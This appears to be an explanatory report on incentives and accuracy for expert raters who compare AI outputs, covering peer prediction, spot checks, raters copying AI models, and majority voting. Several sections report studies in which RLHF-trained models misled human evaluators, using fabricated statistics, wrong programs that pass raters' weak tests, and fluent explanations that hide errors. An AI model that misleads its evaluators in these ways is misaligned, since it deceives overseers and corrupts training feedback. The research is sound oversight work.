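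Without golden questions, an employer can have a senior expert judge a sample of the same pairs and count how often the rater agrees. In Liu and colleagues' model, this works only if careful people nearly always reach the same answer. If a careful rater and the senior expert are each right only 60 per cent of the time, they agree on 52 per cent of pairs. A rater who guessed would agree on 50 per cent, so the senior expert's judgments barely help the employer tell careful work from guessing.

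Liu and colleagues used four existing preference datasets to estimate how many pairs an employer would need to check to tell a fully careful rater from a somewhat less careful one. The estimate was 100 to 500 pairs on three of the datasets, where many pairs were close calls, and far fewer on the fourth, where one output was usually the clear favourite.

They propose a cheaper check, which is to repeat some pairs and measure the rater's agreement with themselves:

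self-agreement = 0.5 + η(1 − δ) / 2

Here δ is the chance that even a careful rater guesses on the second showing. If δ is 0.1, a fully careful rater gives matching answers 95 per cent of the time and a half-careful one 72.5 per cent, as in the golden-question example. The formula assumes that a rater who was careful with a pair the first time will be careful with it again. It needs no answer key or second expert.

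But consistent answers can still be wrong. If pay depended on self-agreement, a rater who always chose the longer output would match themselves every time and earn more than the careful rater. The formula leaves out this case because its careless rater flips a coin. A rater might also remember the pair, or write down each answer in case the pair came up again.

Liu and colleagues designed the method for questions of preference, where consistency may be all an employer can ask for. On a task with a right answer, repeated pairs can still expose raters who click at random. But basing pay mainly on consistency on these pairs would encourage raters to adopt a quick rule and stick to it.

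### Paying for more agreement than chance

Peer prediction pays a rater according to how their answers relate to other raters' answers. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced the method in 2005. Its simplest version pays two raters whenever they agree, but both can then earn full pay by always choosing the first output.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, deal with this by subtracting the agreement that would have happened anyway. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, describe a simple form of the rule that needs only two raters and three items. Both raters judge item 1, while only the first judges item 2 and only the second judges item 3:

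score = (1 if they agree on item 1, otherwise 0) − (1 if the first rater's answer on item 2 matches the second rater's answer on item 3, otherwise 0)

In a pairwise comparison, a rater answers "first" or "second", and the employer shuffles the outputs so that the better one is equally likely to be in either position. Two raters who always choose "first" agree on item 1, but their answers to items 2 and 3 also match, so they score zero. Two raters who flip coins agree on item 1 half the time, and their answers to items 2 and 3 match half the time, so they also average zero.

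Now suppose both raters are right 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently. They agree on the shared item 68 per cent of the time and on the unrelated items 50 per cent of the time, so their average score is 0.18. (Dasgupta and Ghosh's simplified formula omits a factor of two and would give 0.09.) If one rater is careful only half the time, that rater's accuracy falls to 65 per cent and the average score to 0.09. So a rater with a careful partner earns in proportion to their care, and the employer can multiply the score by enough money to cover the effort.

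Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that each rater does best by being careful and honest when everyone else is. They also prove that no other equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies where no rater gains by changing only their own, pays the raters more. Raters who all reversed their answers would earn just as much, since they would still agree with each other, but even a small chance of being matched with a trusted, honest judge would rule this out. The proof assumes that a rater who makes no effort does no better than guessing.

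Dasgupta and Ghosh's original rule covers questions with two possible answers. Shnayder and colleagues' Correlated Agreement mechanism extends it to questions with more. It counts two answers as agreeing if they occur together more often than chance would predict, so a 6 and a 7 for the same proof could count as agreement. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) still treats this mechanism as the standard generalisation of the original rule.

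### When both raters pick the longer output

The subtraction removes the reward for always giving the same answer, but raters can still earn a reward by following the same cue. Suppose two raters always choose the longer output, which appears first in half of the pairs. Their answers always match on the shared item but match only half the time on unrelated items, so their average score is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50.

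| How both raters choose | Agreement on the shared item | Agreement on unrelated items | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first output | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| At random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Carefully, with 80% accuracy | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Always the better output | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Always the longer output | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The raters who pick the longer output earn almost three times as much as the careful ones, and exactly as much as two experts who never make a mistake. They do not need to coordinate, because both can see which output is longer. If the longer output is better half the time, a careful rater whose partner picks the longer one scores zero on average.

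Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, study payment rules that use only the raters' reports and are set without knowing in advance how careful judgments are distributed. They prove that under every such rule, there are situations in which all raters earn more by reporting something easy to notice than by judging carefully. Their main example is peer grading, where students can see an essay's length, formatting and grammatical errors at a glance.

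The argument works because the rule calculates pay from the reports alone, regardless of what kind of information they contain. Suppose raters could report either an essay's quality or its length, which takes no effort to observe. If reporting length pays at least as well as reporting quality, every rater prefers to report length. If reporting quality pays better, swapping the two patterns of reports would make length pay better instead.

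Experiments have given mixed results on how often raters behave this way. Gao and colleagues cite three studies in which people reported truthfully and one in which they settled on uninformative answers. Shnayder and colleagues find the evidence for the problem "compelling". They note that one of the more encouraging studies offered many possible answers, which made it harder for people to coordinate on an uninformative one. A pairwise comparison offers only two answers, so coordination should be easier.

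Gao and colleagues recommend spot checks instead. A trusted evaluator judges a random share of the items, and the rater's pay for those items depends on matching the evaluator's judgment. The rater gets a fixed amount for the rest. In the earlier ball-problem example, care cost the physicist $6.67 and raised the chance of being right from 60 to 90 per cent. To make that care worthwhile for the physicist, the company would have to pay about $111 for a correct choice on a checked comparison if it checked one in five, or about $444 if it checked one in twenty.

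Gao and colleagues prove that, for the peer-prediction rules they examine, combining occasional spot checks with peer prediction for everything else requires at least as many checks as using spot checks alone. When every rater judges by length, one who switches to careful work loses the reward for agreeing, so the incentive from spot checks must outweigh both that loss and the effort. If unchecked items earn a fixed payment instead, the incentive only has to outweigh the effort.

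Dasgupta and Ghosh disagree with Gao and colleagues about random checks, calling them "very wasteful of effort" at the scale that good incentives require. The disagreement is partly about what counts as expensive. Gao and colleagues try to minimise the number of checks and treat the rewards as free, which makes sense for course grades or website points. A company using paid experts must pay for both checks and rewards. It can use fewer checks if it offers larger rewards, but risk-averse experts will dislike pay that depends on a rare check.

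Spot checks also depend on the trusted evaluator's judgment. If the senior expert shares the raters' preference for length, paying raters to match that expert rewards the same mistake.

### Peer prediction between language models

Researchers have recently applied peer prediction to AI models, with scores in place of pay. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, measure how much one model's answer helps to predict another's. A third model, which may be much smaller, estimates the probability of the second answer before and after seeing the first:

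score = log(probability after seeing the first answer) − log(probability before)

If the first answer raises the estimate from 0.2 to 0.4, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. If it lowers the estimate to 0.1, the score is −0.69. The idea is that an informed answer helps predict a less informed one more than the reverse, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong.

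The researchers used these scores to choose better and worse answers for DPO training of a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that had been deliberately trained to be less truthful. This recovered most of the lost truthfulness, even when the predicting model had only 0.135 billion parameters. A model used as a judge did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size, while peer prediction still worked with size differences of more than 100 times.

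Qiu and colleagues' guarantee assumes either that the models start with the same beliefs about how answers are distributed, or that there are many models with a representative range of beliefs. Models that learned from similar data may also share mistakes. If most of them made the same mistake, it would help predict their other answers, so it could score well for much the same reason that following length does. The results are promising for cases where one model deceives and the others do not, but they provide little evidence of how people would respond to such a rule.

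### When the rater asks an AI model

A rater can now avoid the work by pasting both outputs into an AI model and copying its choice. There are few good figures on how common this is, especially among experts. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study in which up to 40 per cent of workers on Mechanical Turk used language models. Those workers were summarising text, which takes far more typing than choosing between two outputs, and both the models and people's habits have changed since.

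The financial temptation is easier to measure. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure effort, such as adding numbers and solving small sudokus. None was a pairwise comparison. The best two models averaged 82.5 per cent correct, and 20 attempts at a task cost less than 25 cents on average. At 25 cents per correct answer, using any of the models would have made a profit of $2.66 to $3.92 per 20 attempts. Choosing the best model for each task would have raised accuracy to 93.1 per cent.

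In some prompts, Belotti and colleagues also promised the models money for correct answers or told them to behave like human participants. Neither had a detectable effect on accuracy. Offering a model a bonus will therefore probably achieve nothing, but a bonus can still lead the person using the model to work harder, check its answer or pay for a better model.

If a careful physicist is right on 80 per cent of pairs and a model on 85 per cent, paying for correct answers to golden questions rewards the physicist for copying the model. The labels become more accurate, but the company pays an expert's rate for answers it could have got from the model for very little. If the physicist is right on 90 per cent of pairs, working independently earns more than copying, but at $14.80 for each of ten golden questions, the extra five percentage points are worth only about $7.40 a batch.

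Choosing golden questions on which a reward model is confident makes it even less risky to copy an AI model's answers, because those are the questions an AI model is most likely to get right. To reward what experts add, a company would need golden questions that current models often get wrong but a specialist can settle by working through them. It would also have to keep replacing those questions as models improved.

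Peer prediction has a similar weakness, because two raters who copy the same model always agree. They average 0.50 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, as they would if they judged by length. To correct this, Zhang and colleagues propose that the employer also ask an AI model to label the items, then subtract the raters' agreement only across items with the same AI label. Two copiers always answer "first" on items the model labels "first", so they agree as often on unrelated items as on a shared one, and their score falls to zero.

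Independent experts still earn something, but less than before. Suppose each expert and the model are right 80 per cent of the time, and all their errors are independent. The experts agree on 68 per cent of shared items. Across different items with the same AI label, they agree about 56 per cent of the time, because the label is already evidence of the right answer. Their average score is about 0.12, compared with 0.18 under the original rule. If the model is right 95 per cent of the time, the score drops to about 0.03, and the employer would have to pay more than five times as much per point to give experts the same reward for care as under the original rule.

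Zhang and colleagues tested the correction's assumptions on two sets of subjective labels and five kinds of language model, using simulated cheating raters. People's answers remained more strongly related to each other than the models' answers did, as long as the cheaters and the employer used the same model. But the models' answers usually stayed somewhat related even after the correction, so copying could still earn a little. The correction works best against raters who copy or guess on some items and do honest work on the rest. Raters who form a judgment first and then blend it with the model's answer are harder to catch, and Zhang and colleagues say that catching them may require many checks against known answers.

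The same adjustment would work for length. An employer can record which output is longer and subtract agreement only across pairs where the longer output is in the same position. Raters who always chose the longer output would then score zero. An employer can adjust this way only for cues it knows about and can measure.

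## Why do careful experts still pick the wrong output, and what helps?

Even if the physicist comparing the two ball solutions wants to choose correctly and will earn a good bonus for doing so, they may still pick Solution B. It may explain its steps more fully and sound more certain. The physicist may run out of time before reaching the wrong fraction, two-fifths, or may not know the right one for a hollow ball. They may also notice the two-fifths but accept it after reading a fluent explanation of why it applies.

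These errors need different remedies. Many raters often make the same error on the same item because they all see the same layout and read the same explanation.

Most people in the experiments below were students, freelancers or website users, and many judged one output at a time. Experts know more, but they can also run out of time or believe a convincing explanation for a wrong answer.

### When the better-looking report is less correct

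The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* tended to prefer longer memos. In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied similar choices between data reports. On their website, a user uploads a dataset and a question, and two AI models each produce a full analysis. The reports appear in random order without the models' names, and the user picks the better one. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models. They had a lot to check, since the average PDF report ran to 13 pages.

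The report with more words won 68.3 per cent of the time. But longer reports also tend to have more tables and charts, so the researchers fitted a statistical model that included nine features and accounted for which AI models were competing. A typical-sized lead in the number of figures multiplied a report's odds of winning by 1.68, enough to turn an even chance into 63 per cent. Leads in the number of tables and in the time the AI had spent were almost as strongly associated with winning. Word count had no clear association with winning after accounting for the other features.

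A preference for figures is not necessarily a mistake, because a good chart can make a result easier to understand. Pairs in which the report with better figures is less correct are more informative. Sun and colleagues had three model judges assess 500 of the pairs, and in 37 of them the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users had chosen the more correct report in 15 of the 37 (40.5 per cent), while the three judges chose it in 25, 29 and 29 (67.6 to 78.4 per cent).

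One of the 500 pairs concerned survival analysis, which estimates how long it takes for an event such as death to occur. The user preferred the report with stronger charts, but all three model judges preferred the other report. Two of them explained that it correctly handled people whose outcome was still unknown when the study ended, and that it did not treat a non-significant difference as proof of no difference. A reader can see a chart at a glance, but has to know some statistics and read closely to notice either of those points.

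The comparison between users and judges is less fair than it looks, because there was no independent answer key. The judges themselves decided which report was more correct, so we would expect them to choose it most of the time. With only 37 pairs, the users' true rate of choosing the more correct report could be anywhere from about 25 to 56 per cent, so they may have done no worse than chance. Sun and colleagues suggest that users look for the main findings of their own analysis and don't fully check the method. An expert paid to judge correctness would have a different aim but would see the same charts.

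### Does an explanation help people spot a wrong answer?

An explanation gives a rater something to check, but it can also make a wrong answer more believable. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested which effect was stronger. They asked 19 undergraduates who had passed a test of mathematics and English reading to judge whether an AI model's answers to 40 competition mathematics problems were correct. Half the answers were wrong. Each student judged eight answers without an explanation and eight others with the model's explanation.

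The students were right 83.6 per cent of the time without an explanation and 80.9 per cent with one. Each figure is based on only 152 judgments, so the difference may be due to chance. A rough 95 per cent range for the effect of explanations runs from a loss of 11 percentage points to a gain of 6, which makes a large benefit unlikely.

One reason may be that students who can solve a problem don't need the explanation. They can compare the answer with their own, just as a physicist who gets 3.4 metres per second can reject solution B without reading it. Three AI models given the same items did benefit from the explanation. When they had to judge at once, they were right 55.0 per cent of the time from the answer alone and 84.8 per cent with the explanation. But when they could reason first, they scored 85.0 per cent without it. The explanation was most useful to raters who could not do the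 work themselves, who are also the least able to notice when it is wrong.

To measure how well explanations expose errors, Zhu and colleagues sort answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a rater judges it correctly without the explanation. They then calculate the rater's accuracy with the explanation in each group and average the four figures:

verifiability = (accuracy in group 1 + group 2 + group 3 + group 4) / 4

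Weighting the groups equally stops raters from scoring well by accepting everything. If a model answers 90 per cent of questions correctly, a rater who accepts every answer is right 90 per cent of the time. On this measure, that rater scores 50 per cent, with 100 per cent in the two groups of right answers and zero in the two groups of wrong ones.

Zhu and colleagues used AI models as raters to follow a small language model, Tulu 3.1 8B, through its training. They looked at wrong answers to school arithmetic problems that the raters had accepted when they saw no explanation. Seeing the explanation led raters to reject 71.7 per cent of these before preference training (DPO), but only 60.2 per cent after it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training made the explanations of wrong answers more fluent and removed clues that something was wrong. They also found that the most accurate models,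 of the seven they compared, tended to have some of the lowest verifiability scores.

Both results could also arise because a better model makes its remaining mistakes on harder questions, where errors are harder to spot however the model explains its answers. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare different models' explanations for the same wrong answers.

### Three minutes with a persuasive argument

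An earlier experiment measured how often people with a reason to be careful miss persuasive mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's outputs from before and after RLHF, without telling them which was which.

In the reading task, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They could see the passage and the model's argument for one of the answers. They earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it and write tests. When completely confident, they earned $9 if they were right and $1 if they were wrong.

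The reading task used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general votes between chatbots.

| Task | Wrong judgments before RLHF | Wrong judgments after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
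| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

RLHF barely changed how often the models were correct, but people approved of their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first row, raters did worse than chance after RLHF.

Laziness does not explain the errors. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF. The programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the passages averaged perhaps 3,700 words (about 5,000 tokens), which would take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so most readers could check only part of a passage.

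The later model also wrote better arguments for wrong answers. The earlier model's arguments sometimes supported one answer at the start and the other by the end, which made its mistakes easy to catch. The later model's arguments were consistent and included more convincing fabricated evidence. For a question about open access journals, it made up statistics, and a rater cited them as a reason to agree. Readers could have searched the passage for the figures, but that would have taken much of their three minutes.

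### How well has that experiment held up?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They report that the training process cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88 per cent of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models did not receive the passage. A model trained this way can still learn to sound right, although it cannot learn to answer correctly.

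The critics repeated one of the two reading experiments with the full passages and a newer model, which they made reason before answering. The model's accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, and there was no sign that it was exploiting the reward model. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell while its reward rose. The original result therefore seems to have depended on several features of the set-up.

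Wen and colleagues told the critics that the missing information was part of the design, because real raters often can't check long sources. Chandna and colleagues reply that the paper never mentions this. They did not rerun the programming experiment or the reading experiment that used the task-specific reward model, but they found that training had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive for a model to mislead people, but doubt that this experiment shows how often that happens in normal training.

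They also did not repeat the human part of the study, which their criticism affects less. The raters had the full passage and a reason to be right, and they still accepted most of the later model's wrong answers, regardless of what produced the arguments. The error rates are good evidence of what people miss in three minutes, but weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF would produce such arguments.

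*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that, after RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80 per cent of a model's responses their top rating. On one benchmark, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words and unverified claims than before, and more often misled with technically true statements.

### Adding information instead of polish

If layout and fluency mislead raters, rewriting the outputs in a plain, uniform style might help. Zhu and colleagues tried numbered steps, formal prose and simple language, again with AI models as raters, but none reliably made errors easier to catch. On the arithmetic problems, all three styles lowered verifiability for all three models tested, by up to 8 points. Making explanations sound less confident also helped little, because the models often couldn't detect their own errors.

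Two other methods helped by adding information from outside the explanation. For mathematics, an AI model compared the answer with several other attempts at the same problem and rewrote the explanation to point out where they disagreed, which raised verifiability by 2.4 to 8.3 points. For the ball problem, the model might add a note that most other attempts used two-thirds. This method wouldn't help if all the attempts made the same mistake.

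The mathematics method did not work consistently on factual questions, so a stronger AI model had to check each claim and mark any that looked wrong. This raised verifiability by 2.6 to 8.6 points, but it only moves the problem to the stronger model, whose mistakes would appear in the explanation as corrections.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues tested similar help on the non-expert raters in their fact-checking experiment. The AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Separate groups of raters saw different parts of this material. The figures below are for the 280 sentences the AI was least sure about.

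| What raters saw from the AI | All 280 sentences | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.4% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |

The last figure is a calculation from the other two in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5 per cent on these sentences. (A chart caption in the paper gives 69.3 per cent for raters with no help, but 67.3 per cent is the figure that fits the two columns on the right.)

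Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did very well when the AI was right and badly when it was wrong. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so overall these raters were not significantly more accurate than raters with no help. They followed the AI despite several warnings that it could be misleading.

Raters who saw only the AI's search results and quotations, and drew their own conclusions, improved when the AI was right and did no worse when it was wrong. Search results alone had almost no effect (68.7 per cent), so much of the benefit seems to have come from picking out the relevant passages. All these kinds of help made raters slower, and search results alone slowed them the most.

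In the ball problem, the equivalent would be showing the physicist a table of moments of inertia next to the two solutions. The physicist could see that the coefficient for a hollow ball is two-thirds without being told which solution the AI preferred. But someone still has to choose what evidence to show, and an AI that picked a table for solid balls would mislead the physicist even if it didn't state a preference.

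### Sending only the doubtful items to people

Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI fact-checker was right 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 80.6 per cent for the majority vote of several unaided people, so replacing the AI with people would have made the labels worse. But the AI was much less accurate on sentences it was unsure about, and people's accuracy dropped less on those sentences.

The researchers measured the AI's confidence by running it 50 times on each sentence and counting how often its valid answers agreed. When 62 per cent or fewer agreed, the researchers used the people's verdict instead, which happened for about 15 per cent of the sentences. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3 per cent with unaided people and to 91.3 per cent with people who saw search results and quotations.

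The gain over the AI alone was 3.6 percentage points, or about 69 more correct labels. Collecting five or six ratings for each of the 280 sentences, at about 15 ratings an hour, would take about 100 hours, or an hour and a half for each extra correct label. If an expert charges $100 an hour, each extra correct label would cost about $150. That may be reasonable for a test that many developers will use, but it is a lot for one label among thousands in a training set.

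The benefit of showing evidence disappeared as raters gained practice. By the later round, unaided raters had reached 74.1 per cent accuracy on the doubtful sentences, and those who saw search results and quotations did no better. Those who saw the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence did significantly worse, at 70.0 per cent. Sending doubtful sentences to people still improved overall accuracy, which was 90.3 per cent when raters had no assistance and 90.5 per cent when they saw evidence.

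These later figures also make the earlier two-point gain from evidence somewhat less certain. The assisted raters in that comparison worked in a later round than the unaided ones, and many could have done the task before, so practice may explain part of their advantage. The researchers also chose the 62 per cent threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which probably made the method look slightly better than it would on new material.

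Experts may be more like the practised raters than the new ones, so they may gain little from evidence they could have found themselves and may do better without the AI's opinion. The method also depends on the AI's confidence being low when it is likely to be wrong. A model that used two-fifths with high confidence in all 50 runs would never send the ball problem to a physicist.

### Other remedies and what they cost

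| Remedy | Error it addresses | Main cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| More time | Missing a flaw that takes long to find | Expert hours | The rater lacks the knowledge |
| Running the code | Trusting a program that looks right | Writing good tests | No test triggers the fault |
| Permission to abstain | Guessing without the knowledge | Fewer labels | The rater is confident but wrong |
| Critique by a model | Missing a flaw, or not knowing it is one | Checking false alarms | The critique is wrong but convincing |
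| Debate between models | Trusting a one-sided explanation | Twice as much to read | The rater can't tell which side is right |

The best evidence for giving raters more time is the answer key that Wen and colleagues used for the reading task, which came from groups of three to five people answering the same questions without a time limit. These groups read the whole passage and settled questions that the three-minute raters got wrong. At $100 an hour, increasing the limit from three minutes to 15 would raise the cost of a judgment from $5 to $25. A developer could save money by starting with a short limit and giving extra time only to raters who say they haven't finished checking.

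More time did not help people who lacked the background. In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban, earning $17.50 a question. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer, then researched it online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was right 75 per cent of the time. Freelancers who had no further help were right 74 per cent of the time, about the same as if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer.

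A second group also received a list from GPT-4 of things to look up, and scored 73 per cent. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even in the wrong ones. Some freelancers could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Among those without the list, accuracy was 74 per cent with or without the bonus offer, though the researchers did not assign the bonus at random. Someone who doesn't know surgery may find a page that supports the AI's answer without realising that it describes a different operation.

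### Tests and the faults they miss

Experts can run a program instead of trusting how it looks, but the result depends on the tests. The students in the programming experiment wrote simple tests, about 2.4 per program in a pilot, and avoided the large numbers and complicated text that often make programs fail. After RLHF, the model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests a student wrote, while those from the earlier model typically failed the first.

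In one example, the later program passed only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests but every test the student wrote. The earlier program, also wrong, passed 58.3 per cent of the benchmark's tests, and its error was easier to find. Training may have encouraged this pattern, because it rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. The later programs were also harder to read, with fewer small named functions, so students had to rely even more on their tests.

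Suppose a fault affects one in ten inputs and a rater picks inputs at random. The faulty program passes all of three tests 73 per cent of the time, but it passes all of 34 tests, the average number in the benchmark, only 3 per cent of the time. If the fault appears only with very large numbers, even 34 tests with small numbers will miss it. A developer could pay a specialist once to write demanding tests for a problem, then run them on every program that tries to solve it. These tests can often replace the comparison.

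### Letting a rater say "I don't know"

An expert who knows the answer to 63 per cent of pairs and has to guess the rest gets about 82 per cent right. If the expert can abstain and always does so instead of guessing, the developer gets only 63 labels from 100 pairs, but all of them are right. The other 37 pairs can go to a specialist.

The pay has to allow for raters saying they are unsure. Jain and colleagues counted "can't confidently assess" as a mistake and asked raters to avoid it. Wen and colleagues paid programmers only $2 for saying they were unsure. A programmer with no idea whether a program worked could earn more by claiming to be certain, which paid $9 if right and $1 if wrong, or $5 on average. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage unsure answers, and they warn against treating the stated confidence as a true probability.

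The "unsure" payment would have to be $7 ($1 + 0.75 × $8) to make abstaining worthwhile for a rater who is less than 75 per cent sure. But a rater could then collect $7 for every program without reading any of them. An employer can limit this by capping abstentions or including golden questions that a competent rater should be able to answer.

Abstaining helps only when raters know they are unsure. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, more of the readers were completely confident that a wrong answer was right after RLHF. The programmers were more cautious and mostly moved to 75 per cent confidence. A physicist who has just read a convincing defence of the two-fifths would see no reason to abstain.

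### Critiques and debates

A critique can save an expert a long search by showing what to check. If an AI-generated critique flags the two-fifths as wrong because the ball is hollow, the physicist can look up the fraction in seconds. But Jain and colleagues note that people working with OpenAI's CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone, and that a critic that finds more real problems also tends to report more false ones.

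Suppose exactly one output in each pair is flawed. A critic flags 80 per cent of the flawed outputs but wrongly flags 20 per cent of the sound ones. A rater who trusts the critic, and guesses when it flags both outputs or neither, is right 80 per cent of the time. A rater who recognises every false alarm, but finds no flaws without help, is right 90 per cent of the time. The extra ten percentage points come entirely from the rater's ability to check the critic, and a rater who can't check it is no more accurate than the critic alone.

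In a debate, one model argues for each output, so the rater hears a case against the wrong one. Jain and colleagues tried a simple version that showed raters two AI fact-checks with opposite conclusions. These raters were right 64.9 per cent of the time, compared with 67.3 per cent for raters with no help, though the difference may be due to chance. They did not follow the AI's mistakes, but they also did not benefit when it was right, and they may have ignored the fact-checks. This version had twice as much text as any other, and the researchers had not trained the AI to argue both sides.

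Recchia and colleagues had a slightly better result in their first experiment, in which half of the participants read an argument for each answer before questioning the AI model. Those participants were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the others, but the difference could be due to chance. Seeing both arguments clearly improved accuracy on questions the model itself got wrong, which is where a rater most needs help, though this result was exploratory. Neither group beat the model's own accuracy of 75 per cent.

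In the research that Jain and colleagues review, debate has worked best when the debaters know something the judge doesn't, such as the contents of a passage the judge can't see. When the judge has the same information, debate adds little, and further rounds of argument don't help. An expert comparing two solutions usually has both in full, so the main benefit of debate would be to direct the expert's attention to the disputed step.

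Hearing only one side may become riskier as models improve. Recchia and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single AI model argued for one answer per question, which was wrong half the time. Judges agreed with stronger models more often, and so became less accurate.

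## Can many unreliable judgments add up to a reliable one?

A developer who can't make each expert more accurate can ask several experts about the same pair and take the majority choice. The mathematical case for this goes back to a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Condorcet assumed that a question has two possible answers, that every voter has the same chance, above 50 per cent, of choosing correctly, and that voters make their mistakes independently. Under these assumptions, if group sizes are odd to prevent ties, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right, and the majority of a very large group is almost certain to be right.

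Suppose each rater is right 67 per cent of the time, about as often as the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* matched the intended order. A majority of three is right if all three raters are right or if exactly two are:

0.67³ + 3 × 0.67² × 0.33 = 0.301 + 0.444 = 0.745

Three raters are therefore right about 75 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives about 80 per cent for five raters and about 88 per cent for eleven. Going from one rater to three triples what the developer pays and raises accuracy by eight percentage points. Gaining another 13 points takes eight more raters.

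### Why experts' votes are seldom independent

Experts who vote in secret and never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) attributes this to common causes. Voters may see the same evidence, have learned the same concepts and methods, or work in the same noisy room. If one voter is wrong, their shared evidence is more likely to be misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too.

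Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that members of many expert panels, like jurors, respond to a shared body of evidence, not directly to the truth. In a pairwise comparison, that evidence is mostly the two outputs. If one legal memo cites an invented case that looks real, every lawyer who doesn't look it up sees the same false support.

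For some questions, such as the neuroscientists' choice between real and altered abstracts, even a perfect reading of the evidence can lead to the wrong answer. Physicists can work out the ball problem with certainty, but most of them could still make the same mistake by overlooking the two-fifths.

Condorcet's two main assumptions are also hard to satisfy together. Across all pairs, a physicist is probably right more often than not, but different physicists make errors on the same difficult pairs. If we look only at pairs in which a wrong fraction is well hidden, the physicists' errors may be independent, but most of their choices may be wrong.

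A later theorem by Dietrich and Spiekermann allows for misleading items, on which people tend to be wrong. They assume that accuracy on an item is at least as likely to be a given distance above 50 per cent as the same distance below it. Majority votes in larger groups are still more accurate, but only up to a limit. That limit is the share of items on which people tend to be right, plus half the share on which they are equally likely to be right or wrong.

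For example, suppose raters are right 75 per cent of the time on 84 per cent of pairs, and only 25 per cent of the time on the other 16 per cent, where the worse output looks better. Their average accuracy is again 67 per cent:

| Number of raters | Majority accuracy if all pairs are equally hard | Majority accuracy if 16% of pairs are misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 75% | 73% |
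| 5 | 80% | 77% |
| 11 | 88% | 82% |
| Very many | Almost 100% | 84% |

With three raters, the two cases are hard to tell apart. With a very large group, the majority in the second case is still wrong on every misleading pair. Its margin on those pairs is about three votes to one, the same as on the other pairs, so readers can't use the margin to identify the misleading ones.

### Five ratings that were worth less than five

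Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment provides a test of the theory, although the raters were not experts and judged single sentences. In the first round, individual ratings were right 75.1 per cent of the time across all 1,918 sentences. The majority of about 5.5 ratings per sentence was right 80.6 per cent of the time. Five independent raters with the same accuracy would have reached about 90 per cent. (An appendix gives 84.7 per cent for what appears to be the same majority vote, which is still well short of 90.)

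The gain from pooling was also small in a later round. By then, individual ratings were 82.7 per cent accurate and majority votes 85.8 per cent, with an average of 3.6 ratings per sentence. If the raters' errors had been independent, a majority vote of three would have been right about 92 per cent of the time.

Unequal difficulty could explain the shortfall even if no items mislead the raters. If raters are right 95 per cent of the time on half the items and 55 per cent on the rest, pooling five votes adds little on the easy half, where they are already nearly always right, and little on the hard half, where each vote is barely better than a coin toss. Shared errors could produce the same result. If raters are right 92 per cent of the time on most items but only 8 per cent on a misleading fifth, pooling five votes corrects the occasional slips but leaves the misleading items wrong.

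| | Unequal difficulty | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on each kind of item | 95% on half, 55% on half | 92% on four-fifths, 8% on one-fifth |
| Accuracy of one rater | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy of a majority of 5 | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy of a majority of 101 | 92% | 80% |
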